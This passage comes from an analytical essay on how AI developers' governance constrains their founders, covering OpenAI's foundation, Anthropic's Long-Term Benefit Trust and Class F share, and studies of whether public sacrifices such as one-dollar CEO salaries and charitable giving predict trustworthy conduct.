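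The foundation also has a new reason to hesitate over safety decisions that would lower OpenAI's value. It holds about $130 billion of the company's equity, so a decision that cut the company's value by a tenth would leave it with $13 billion less to spend on charity. Even entirely unselfish directors could find that hard to accept.

People at OpenAI can still refuse Altman something he wants, as they did when he proposed the $500 million investment in Helion. But turning down a deal is much easier than dismissing a chief executive, because nobody threatens to resign over a rejected investment.

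The chapter suggests changing what superstakeholders are paid with. A company could give staff more shares if it met safety goals and fewer if it had accidents. But safety is hard to measure, and some dangers may appear long after staff receive their shares, which typically takes about three years. Another proposal is low-interest debt that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission. If it turned into a tenth of the company, the existing owners would keep nine tenths, so they would gain from abandoning the mission only if that raised the company's value by more than 11%. According to the chapter, too few investors would probably lend on such terms.

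### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to commit itself to safety while letting investors profit, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The trust holds a single Class T share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. Neither the share nor the trustees' position is meant to give the trustees a financial interest in Anthropic, so they should find it easier than OpenAI's foundation to accept a fall in the company's value.

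The trust can't dismiss Dario Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, but would have to elect directors willing to do it. Its majority on the board has also been fragile. According to the Harvard Law Review chapter's reading of the charter, the trust would gain the right to elect a majority in 2025 at the latest. But its appointees didn't become a majority until April 2026, according to Kingston, a professor of business ethics who has followed the trust. One of them, Jay Kreps, resigned the next month.

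loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, described the position in early October. The board had seven seats, and the trust was entitled to fill four, but it hadn't replaced Kreps. That left three directors from the trust facing the two Amodeis and a director whom investors had elected. The chief executive could break ties unless he had a conflict of interest. On any question that split the board along those lines, Dario Amodei would therefore have decided the outcome. He presumably couldn't have broken a tie over his own dismissal, but a tied motion to dismiss him would have failed anyway. The trustees could have ended this weakness at any time by filling the seat.

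TIME reports that after Altman's dismissal, worried investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there, and he told them it couldn't. His answer would have reassured them, but it might have been less reassuring to someone counting on the trust to remove a wayward founder.

Suppliers could limit the trust's power too. Amazon and Google hold mainly Class N shares, which normally carry no votes, but Anthropic depends on their data centers. thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the company owes around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years and can't cancel most of the contracts. That averages $45 billion to $64 billion a year. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year at that rate, so if directors stopped selling a major model for safety reasons, the company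 could soon struggle to pay for its cloud contracts from revenue. Anthropic's $131 billion in cash and short-term investments would cover two or three years of average payments, which gives its directors more freedom to act than most boards would have.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees. Since then, trustees have served one-year terms and elected their own successors. The founders formally have no say in these elections, but trustees who choose one another may not be very independent of the board that chose the first group. Turnover has been high. Two of the original five had left without replacement when the chapter was written, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge whose appointment Anthropic (2026) announced in January, was not among the trustees by late October.

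In *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) listed four trustees and one empty seat. The trustees are the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. They are distinguished and have little obvious reason to do the founders favors. But thezvi thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. This matters because trustees can't respond to a departure from the mission if they don't recognize it.

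Few people can sue Anthropic's trustees for neglecting their duty. The company's lawyers have described the right to sue as belonging to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. According to the Harvard Law Review chapter, stockholders might sue trustees who hurt profits, but they are unlikely to sue trustees who allow something unsafe and lucrative. At OpenAI, by contrast, a state attorney general can sue the nonprofit's directors.

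In 2023, Anthropic's founders gave up the right to choose most of the company's directors, but a young company that needs billions of dollars usually has to give its investors board seats anyway. If the founders would otherwise have lost those seats to Amazon, Google or venture capitalists, they gave up little by handing them to a friendly trust, and may even have benefited. Their loss was large only if they could have raised the money and kept control of the board.

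### The Class F share

Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that it had closed its offering of 1.127 billion Class A shares. Just before the offering, it issued the Class F share to Founder LLC, whose members are the seven co-founders. The share carries 50.1% of the general vote, including in elections of the directors whom the trust doesn't choose, and issuing more shares doesn't reduce that percentage.

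After the offering, each founder's own shares carry about 1.6% of the total vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Together, the seven founders have about 11% from those shares, and the Class F share brings them to about 61% on the matters where it carries votes. Without it, the Class A shares would carry all the votes on those matters, and the founders would hold about 22%.

| Founders' combined share of the general vote | Without Class F | With Class F |
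|---|---|---|
| With their present shares | 22% | 61% |
| After giving away 80% of them | 4% | 52% |

The Class F share makes the donation pledge much easier to keep, because the founders can give away most of their money without losing their majority. Lichtenberg reports that a founder could give away as much as 98% of her shares and still have a say in how the controlling vote is cast. This arrangement would appeal equally to a founder who wanted power more than money and to one who wanted to fund charities without giving shareholders control of the mission.

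No single founder controls the share. Each of the seven has one vote on how to use it, and any four can decide, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes. If they can't reach a majority, the share generally follows the split among Class A votes. Requiring a majority offers some protection against founders changing their minds. If each founder independently had a 20% chance of abandoning the mission over a decade, the chance that at least four would do so would be only about 3%. But seven colleagues who have worked together for years and own similar fortunes are unlikely to change their minds independently. The protection also weakens as founders leave. If only three remained, two could decide, and the chance would rise to about 10%.

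The Class F share has no fixed expiry date. It starts to lapse once Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days in a row, so at least five must leave first. Libnanews' *Anthropic* reports that, under the final prospectus, Anthropic takes the share back without payment after a further 450 days. Dissolving Founder LLC can also end the arrangement. Once the share is gone, Class A shareholders elect the directors whom the trust doesn't choose, and the board divides into three groups elected in different years, according to KSL. A hostile buyer would then need more than one annual meeting to replace all of those directors. The trust keeps its Class T share, which has no expiry date.

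### Who can overrule the trust

The rules for overruling the trust have been harder to determine than those for the Class F share. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a 2024 blog post, quotes Anthropic's description of "failsafe" provisions that let stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent if large enough supermajorities agree. Anthropic's description did not specify how large. In June 2026 Fortune was still reporting that a supermajority of investors could end the trust.

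In October, loops found no such override in the company's charter. The charter allowed the Class T share to be converted into an ordinary one, but only with the consent of the trust and supermajorities of several classes of stock. loops presumed that the override was in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

thezvi reads the October share filing as giving the founders the means to overrule the trust if employees side with them. Employees other than the co-founders receive Class E shares, which carry votes only on certain limited matters and which expire when the Class F share does. On that reading, the founders can't overrule the trust alone, and the strength of the check depends on how large a majority of employees they need. It also depends on which employees count most. Since Class E votes go almost entirely by the number of shares that each person has pledged to charity,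 50 early employees who had each pledged 4 million shares would outvote 1,900 who had each pledged 100,000.

The same kind of alliance between founders and staff defeated OpenAI's board in 2023. Altman's supporters among the staff had to threaten to resign, but Anthropic's founders and staff would have a lawful way to overrule the trustees. Employees might use it to protect the mission from bad trustees, or to protect the value of their shares from cautious ones. Staff who have promised much of their wealth to charity may be less selfish than most, but their charities also benefit when the share price rises.

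### Taking power back or shielding the mission

The drafts of the share filing support the suspicion that the founders took back power they had ceded. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compared the drafts and found that the first had no founder share and left control with the trust. Anthropic added the Class F share in a later draft, and the founders gained a majority of the general vote, with no time limit, just as the company was becoming very valuable. Daniela Amodei also sits on the committee that handles board nominations, a role Nasdaq's rules would normally reserve for independent directors. On this account, the founders won trust in 2023 by giving power away, then took much of that power back once they had less need to be trusted.

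The founders' defenders can answer that the founders took these votes from shareholders and not from the trust. The trust still elects most of the board, and the Class F share carries no vote in those elections. The founders had never held extra votes before, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, so they were not regaining something they once had. Anthropic also asked its existing shareholders to approve the change, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Hart and Zingales recommend unequal votes, among other defenses, to founders who want to keep a company clean. They worried about takeover bids and shareholder campaigns, which a listed company faces.

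That defense is convincing on mergers, shareholder proposals and the minority of board seats, though the danger was not immediate. The shares sold in the offering are only about 15% of Class A, so new public investors would have had fewer votes than the founders even without the Class F share. The danger would have grown as early investors and employees sold their shares and the founders gave theirs away.

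Protection from shareholders doesn't explain why the founders should be able to override the trust. For that protection, they would need enough votes to stop outside investors from ending the trust, but they could leave themselves unable to end it. A sincere founder might still want an override because the trustees choose their own successors and no outsider can vote them out, so nobody else could easily step in if they lost interest in the mission or fell under someone's influence. That justifies an emergency power, but not necessarily one that the founders initiate. Anthropic could let its independent directors begin an override, or require a court to find that the trustees had neglected their duty. Either change would leave the founders as well protected from shareholders as they are now.

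## Whether sacrifice predicts later conduct

The terms of a trust or a pledge limit what a founder can do, but a receiver still has to guess how she will behave within them. One way to check that guess is to see what other people did after giving something up in public. Researchers have done this with chief executives who worked for a dollar a year and with volunteers who gave away small sums in laboratory games. Neither group is much like the founders of an AI company, but these studies test signaling theory's assumption that people who make a sacrifice differ from those who don't.

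### Chief executives on a dollar a year

In 1978 Lee Iacocca, who ran the carmaker Chrysler, took a salary of one dollar while he was asking Congress for a loan guarantee. The heads of Apple, Google and Cisco later took one-dollar salaries too. In Fortune, Kimes (2011) called the practice a grand gesture that broadcasts confidence in the business, but added that it might be a smokescreen.

In *Why Do Some CEOs Work for a One-Dollar Salary?* (2011), Loureiro, Makhija and Zhang started with 100 American chief executives whom a standard database listed as earning a dollar or less at some point between 1992 and 2005. They dropped 24 who had served for less than a year and read the company filings for the other 76. About a third of these, 26 executives, had not made the apparent sacrifice because they had received their pay in some other way. Twenty-one drew it from another source, four took consulting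 fees and one had collected the money in advance.

Loureiro and colleagues compared the remaining 50 one-dollar chief executives with those of 246 companies in the same industries. At the median, the one-dollar executives gave up about $610,000 in salary and received about $2 million more in options than the others. After adjusting for differences such as company size, risk and profitability, the researchers found that total pay was about the same in both groups. The later published version, *One dollar CEOs* (Loureiro, Makhija and Zhang, 2019), reported that the one-dollar executives earned more than their peers.

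Companies whose executives took a $1 salary performed about as well as the others in the first year, but over three years their shares lagged by nearly 1% a month, or more than a quarter in total. By then, four in ten of these companies had disappeared.

The executives were also unusually powerful. Thirty percent of them were on Forbes's list of the 400 richest Americans, compared with under 5% of the control group, and on average they owned 10% of their companies rather than 3%. Only a third of their companies had an independent committee setting pay, compared with two thirds of the control companies. Loureiro and colleagues concluded that the dollar salary was camouflage for other pay and perks that might have caused public outrage. Carl Yankowski, who ran the company behind the Palm Pilot, called the dollar salary "good personal marketing that's worth a fortune in publicity".

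Their evidence about pay is stronger than their evidence about motive. To show that the executives had outrage to fear, they searched the news and found explicit stories about 25 of the 50. They reached 39 by also counting everyone who owned more than 5% of the company, because they presumed that such people draw undeserved benefits. They give no matching count for the control group, so it isn't clear that the dollar executives were more exposed than other rich bosses. Some of the dollar executives did give something up. When Sidney Taurel of the drugmaker Eli Lilly cut his salary to a dollar in 2002, the company did not make up the difference.

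Hamm, Jung and Wang (2015), in *Making Sense of One Dollar CEO Salaries*, reached a more favorable conclusion. They studied 93 chief executives between 1993 and 2011 and grouped them by the reason the company gave for the one-dollar salary. In one group, the company said it wanted to align the executive's interests with shareholders'. In the other, the company was in a slump or a crisis, or had taken a government bailout.

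| | Loureiro and colleagues | Hamm and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives | 50, from 1992 to 2005 | 93, from 1993 to 2011 |
| Other pay | Options made up for the lost salary | Bonuses, options and shares also fell at companies in crisis |
| Later returns to shareholders | Lower than at similar companies | Higher than at similar companies where the stated aim was alignment |
| Poor share price beforehand | No effect on who took a dollar | Made a dollar salary more likely |
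| Explanation | Camouflage | Sacrifice in a crisis, confidence in a growing company |

Part of the disagreement probably comes from the dates, since the later sample includes the 2008 financial crisis. Senators then pressed the heads of the three American carmakers to accept a one-dollar salary, and an executive in that position could hardly have taken a large option grant instead. The rest may come from how the studies sorted their cases. Loureiro and colleagues doubted the stated reasons and found that companies where better alignment would have helped most, by the usual measures, were no more likely to adopt one-dollar salaries. They also split their sample in four other ways, including by past performance, and found no significant difference in later returns, though with only 50 cases they could easily have missed one.

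Investors don't seem to agree about one-dollar salaries either. In *The curious case of one-dollar CEO salaries*, Danielova and Liao (2024) found that share prices rose when the announcement suggested that the executive's interests would match the shareholders'. Loureiro and colleagues had found no significant price movement in the three days around the announcements they studied.

In their summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2015), Hamm and colleagues estimated that executives at the crisis companies may have kept their jobs about a year and a half longer by taking a $1 salary. Their other pay fell too, so they did give up money, but they gained time in charge. This modest finding may be the most useful one for judging AI founders, because a founder who wants power more than money would gladly make the same trade.

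Most dollar executives gave up cash and kept or increased their stakes, which is close to Leland and Pyle's signal of confidence and the reverse of what Altman did. Both studies also judge later conduct mainly by shareholder returns, which can rise or fall whether or not an executive keeps her promises.

### Donors and punishers in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments measure trustworthiness more directly. In a trust game, one player decides how much money to send to another, who then decides how much to send back. The experimenters multiply one of the transfers, so both can gain if the second player is fair, but a selfish second player keeps everything.

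Fehrler and Przepiorka (2013), in *Charitable Giving as a Signal of Trustworthiness*, gave 42 people 16 Swiss francs each and let them donate 6 to a charity such as Médecins Sans Frontières. In the trust game that followed, the 26 donors sent back more than the non-donors, although they had less left to send. Donating was therefore an honest signal of trustworthiness, and the other players read it correctly, expecting donors to send back more.

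Donating worked as a signal because it cost more than it brought in. The other players sent donors 2.45 francs more than they sent non-donors, so a selfish player who donated only to attract that money would have paid 6 francs and ended up 3.55 francs worse off. Had the extra money been 7 francs, even selfish players would have profited from donating, and a donation would have been much weaker evidence about the donor.

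Most of the 2.45 francs came from players rewarding generosity, or punishing the lack of it, rather than from trust. Fehrler and Przepiorka also had people play a version in which the second player could send nothing back, and donors still received 1.96 francs more than non-donors. The researchers estimated that only about 0.45 francs came from expecting donors to return more, and a simpler measure of trust showed no significant difference. Similarly, people who admire a founder's generosity may give her leeway without having concluded anything about how she will use it.

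In *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016), the costly act was paying to punish a stranger who had been selfish to someone else. About 1,200 pairs took part online. Some players could punish, some could help a stranger by sharing money, and some could do both. Their partners saw what they did and then played a trust game with them.

| Signal | Extra money partners sent | Extra money returned |
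|---|---|---|
| Punishing, when it was the only option | 16 points | 8 points |
| Punishing, when helping was also possible | 4 points | None |
| Helping, when it was the only option | 39 points | 25 points |
| Helping, when punishing was also possible | 37 points | 22 points |

The figures are percentage points, comparing players who sent the signal with those who didn't. Players who punished were more trustworthy when they had no better way to show it. Once players could also help, their partners could learn almost nothing from punishment, and fewer players punished (30%, down from 41%). About four in five players helped, so declining to help was more informative than helping.

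Receivers could infer more about a founder from a revocable pledge if she had no way to make an irrevocable gift. Since she can give shares away permanently, their judgment of the pledge should take into account that she hasn't yet done so, allowing for any lock-up that prevents it.

*Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments on whether it matters how a person decides to cooperate. In the first, some players could choose whether to look up the exact cost of cooperating before they agreed to it. In the second, the researchers measured how long players thought about the cost. People were more likely to cooperate without calculating when others could watch them decide. Those who did so seemed more trustworthy to others and were in fact more trustworthy. If this holds for founders, one who gives up equity without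 asking what it might be worth is more likely to be trustworthy than one who has clearly worked it out.

That result now looks doubtful. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, retested one central finding from each of 26 papers published between 2015 and 2018. Fourteen held up, and the effects were on average less than half their original size. The retest of a finding from the paper on uncalculating cooperation used 1,826 people, two and a half times the original number. It failed to replicate the finding, according to FORRT's *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, an entry in an online record of replications. One failure doesn't refute the rest of the paper, but a receiver shouldn't put much weight on how impulsively a founder made her sacrifice.

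The timing of a sacrifice may be a better guide. In *Natural and Strategic Generosity as Signals of Trustworthiness* (Gambetta and Przepiorka, 2014), people divided money with a stranger, either generously or meanly, before playing a trust game. Only some knew beforehand that the division might affect whether others trusted them later. A generous choice was more persuasive when the person had made it without knowing this and the other player could be sure it was real. When players could lie about their choice, the mean ones did and then proved untrustworthy.

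By that standard, Dario Amodei's student pledge and Altman's unadvertised refusal of shares in 2019 are better evidence than the 80% pledge. That pledge became public in the year of Anthropic's share sale, when its founders knew the public was watching.

In all of these experiments, players decide whether to betray a partner minutes after making the sacrifice, for sums about as small as the ones they gave up. The experiments therefore could not identify a founder who stays honest only until the stakes have grown a thousandfold.

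### Three choices where the mission had a price

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each made choices that arguably set the mission against money or power. The clearest example is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in February. Anthropic had a defense contract worth up to $200 million, and it barred the military from using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop the two limits. The administration then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its sales to other firms that work for the military.

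The contract was small for a company of Anthropic's size. A founder with 1.4% of the shares, roughly what each held at the November offering, bore less than $3 million of the lost revenue. The label could have cost much more. If it had cut the company's value by $20 billion, each founder's stake would have fallen by about $280 million, though the founders had already promised four fifths of that to charity. Other shareholders would have lost about $18 billion. The department had threatened the label beforehand, so Anthropic had a fair idea of what it could lose when it refused. That makes the refusal better evidence than if the loss had come as a surprise.

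A strategic founder who cared about the next year's revenue would have signed, but one who looked further ahead might have refused, because giving way could have driven away engineers whom rivals were eager to hire, and standing firm was likely to impress customers who worry about surveillance. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within hours and said it contained similar limits. But the two companies were not choosing between identical contracts, so the contrast is weak evidence of what Altman would have done in Amodei's place.

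In the same week, Anthropic loosened its own Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy, first published in 2023, had committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. The revised version dropped the promise to do this regardless of what its rivals did. Anthropic argued that the world would be no safer if a careful developer stopped while others continued.

Keeping the promise might eventually have lost Anthropic its place among the leading developers, which would have hurt the founders and other shareholders. Dropping it damaged their reputation for caution, and any added danger falls on the public. A strategic founder would have dropped it and given the same reason. So might a sincere one, who could honestly believe that the mission needs Anthropic to stay in the race. The episode does show how weakly a public promise can bind a company. Nine months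 later investors valued Anthropic at about $1.4 trillion, so if they punished it for the retreat, the penalty wasn't large enough to notice. The founders can also revoke their donation pledges, and a receiver could reasonably treat the policy as a single example of how they handle a promise that has become burdensome.

OpenAI's decision in September not to list its shares in 2026 is the hardest of these to interpret. A private company can hold back a model or spend heavily on safety without an immediate drop in its share price, so a founder might delay a listing for the sake of the mission. But companies also delay because they expect a better price later or don't want to publish their accounts yet.

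The cost of waiting fell mostly on people other than Altman. Suppose that a shareholder would accept 5% less to be able to sell freely a year sooner. A year's delay would then cost Greg Brockman, whose stake is worth nearly $30 billion, about $1.5 billion. It would cost Altman almost nothing directly because he holds no shares, although he may have to wait longer for any award that comes with a listing. A strategic chief executive in his position could therefore wait at little personal expense. Altman's statement that the mission ranks ahead of the share price is also easier to make while OpenAI has no public share price.

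The next table applies Bayes' rule to the three choices, using invented but plausible figures for a receiver who starts at 50%.

| Choice | Sincere founders who would make it | Strategic founders who would make it | Chance that the founder is sincere afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the Pentagon's terms | 80% | 40% | 67% |
| Drop the promise to pause alone | 60% | 90% | 40% |
| Postpone the listing | 50% | 50% | 50% |

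Together, Anthropic's two choices would raise this receiver's estimate from 50% to 57%. If she instead thought that 70% of strategic founders would have refused the Pentagon to keep their staff and customers happy, her estimate would fall to 43%. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth, so it is unclear whether Anthropic's conduct in February counts for or against its founders.

### A comparison that would be informative

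More cases of this kind wouldn't help much, because companies made these decisions. Directors, lawyers and large investors all had a say, and the founders bore only a small part of the cost. Anthropic's seven founders also act together, so their record is closer to one observation than seven. Altman and the Anthropic founders have all made some sacrifice, so there is no comparison group of founders who made none. The Giving Pledge's record also lacks a comparison group.

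A better study would start with founders who had a real opportunity to give something up. The researcher would record which of them did, and value each sacrifice at what the founder could have expected to lose at the time, minus whatever came back by other routes, as Loureiro and colleagues did with options. She would match each founder who made a sacrifice with one of similar wealth, in a similar business, who didn't. She would also keep founders whose companies later failed, because dropping them would limit the sample to those who had been lucky.

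To test whether sacrifice predicts later conduct, a researcher would need a list of occasions when serving the mission would have meant a personal loss for the founder, compiled by people who didn't know which founders had made the sacrifice. The outcome to measure is what each founder chose on those occasions. Share prices would instead reflect how well the founder ran the company, and public statements shouldn't count because founders give up little by making them.

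Suppose that founders who had made a sacrifice chose the mission 60% of the time and other founders chose it 40% of the time. A researcher would need about 95 founders in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. The leading AI companies don't have 190 founders who have faced such a choice, so the study would have to include other industries in which founders profess a mission, such as medicine and education. If the rates were 80% and 20%, about a dozen founders in each group would probably be enough. A study of modest size could therefore rule out a strong link between sacrifice and later conduct, which the few AI cases so far can't do.

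It would also help to include founders who were forced to give up their shares, for instance by a regulator or an investor. If they behaved as well afterwards as founders who volunteered, the benefit would come from having no stake, and the sacrifice would reveal little about character. Better conduct by the volunteers would be evidence that sacrifice works as a signal.
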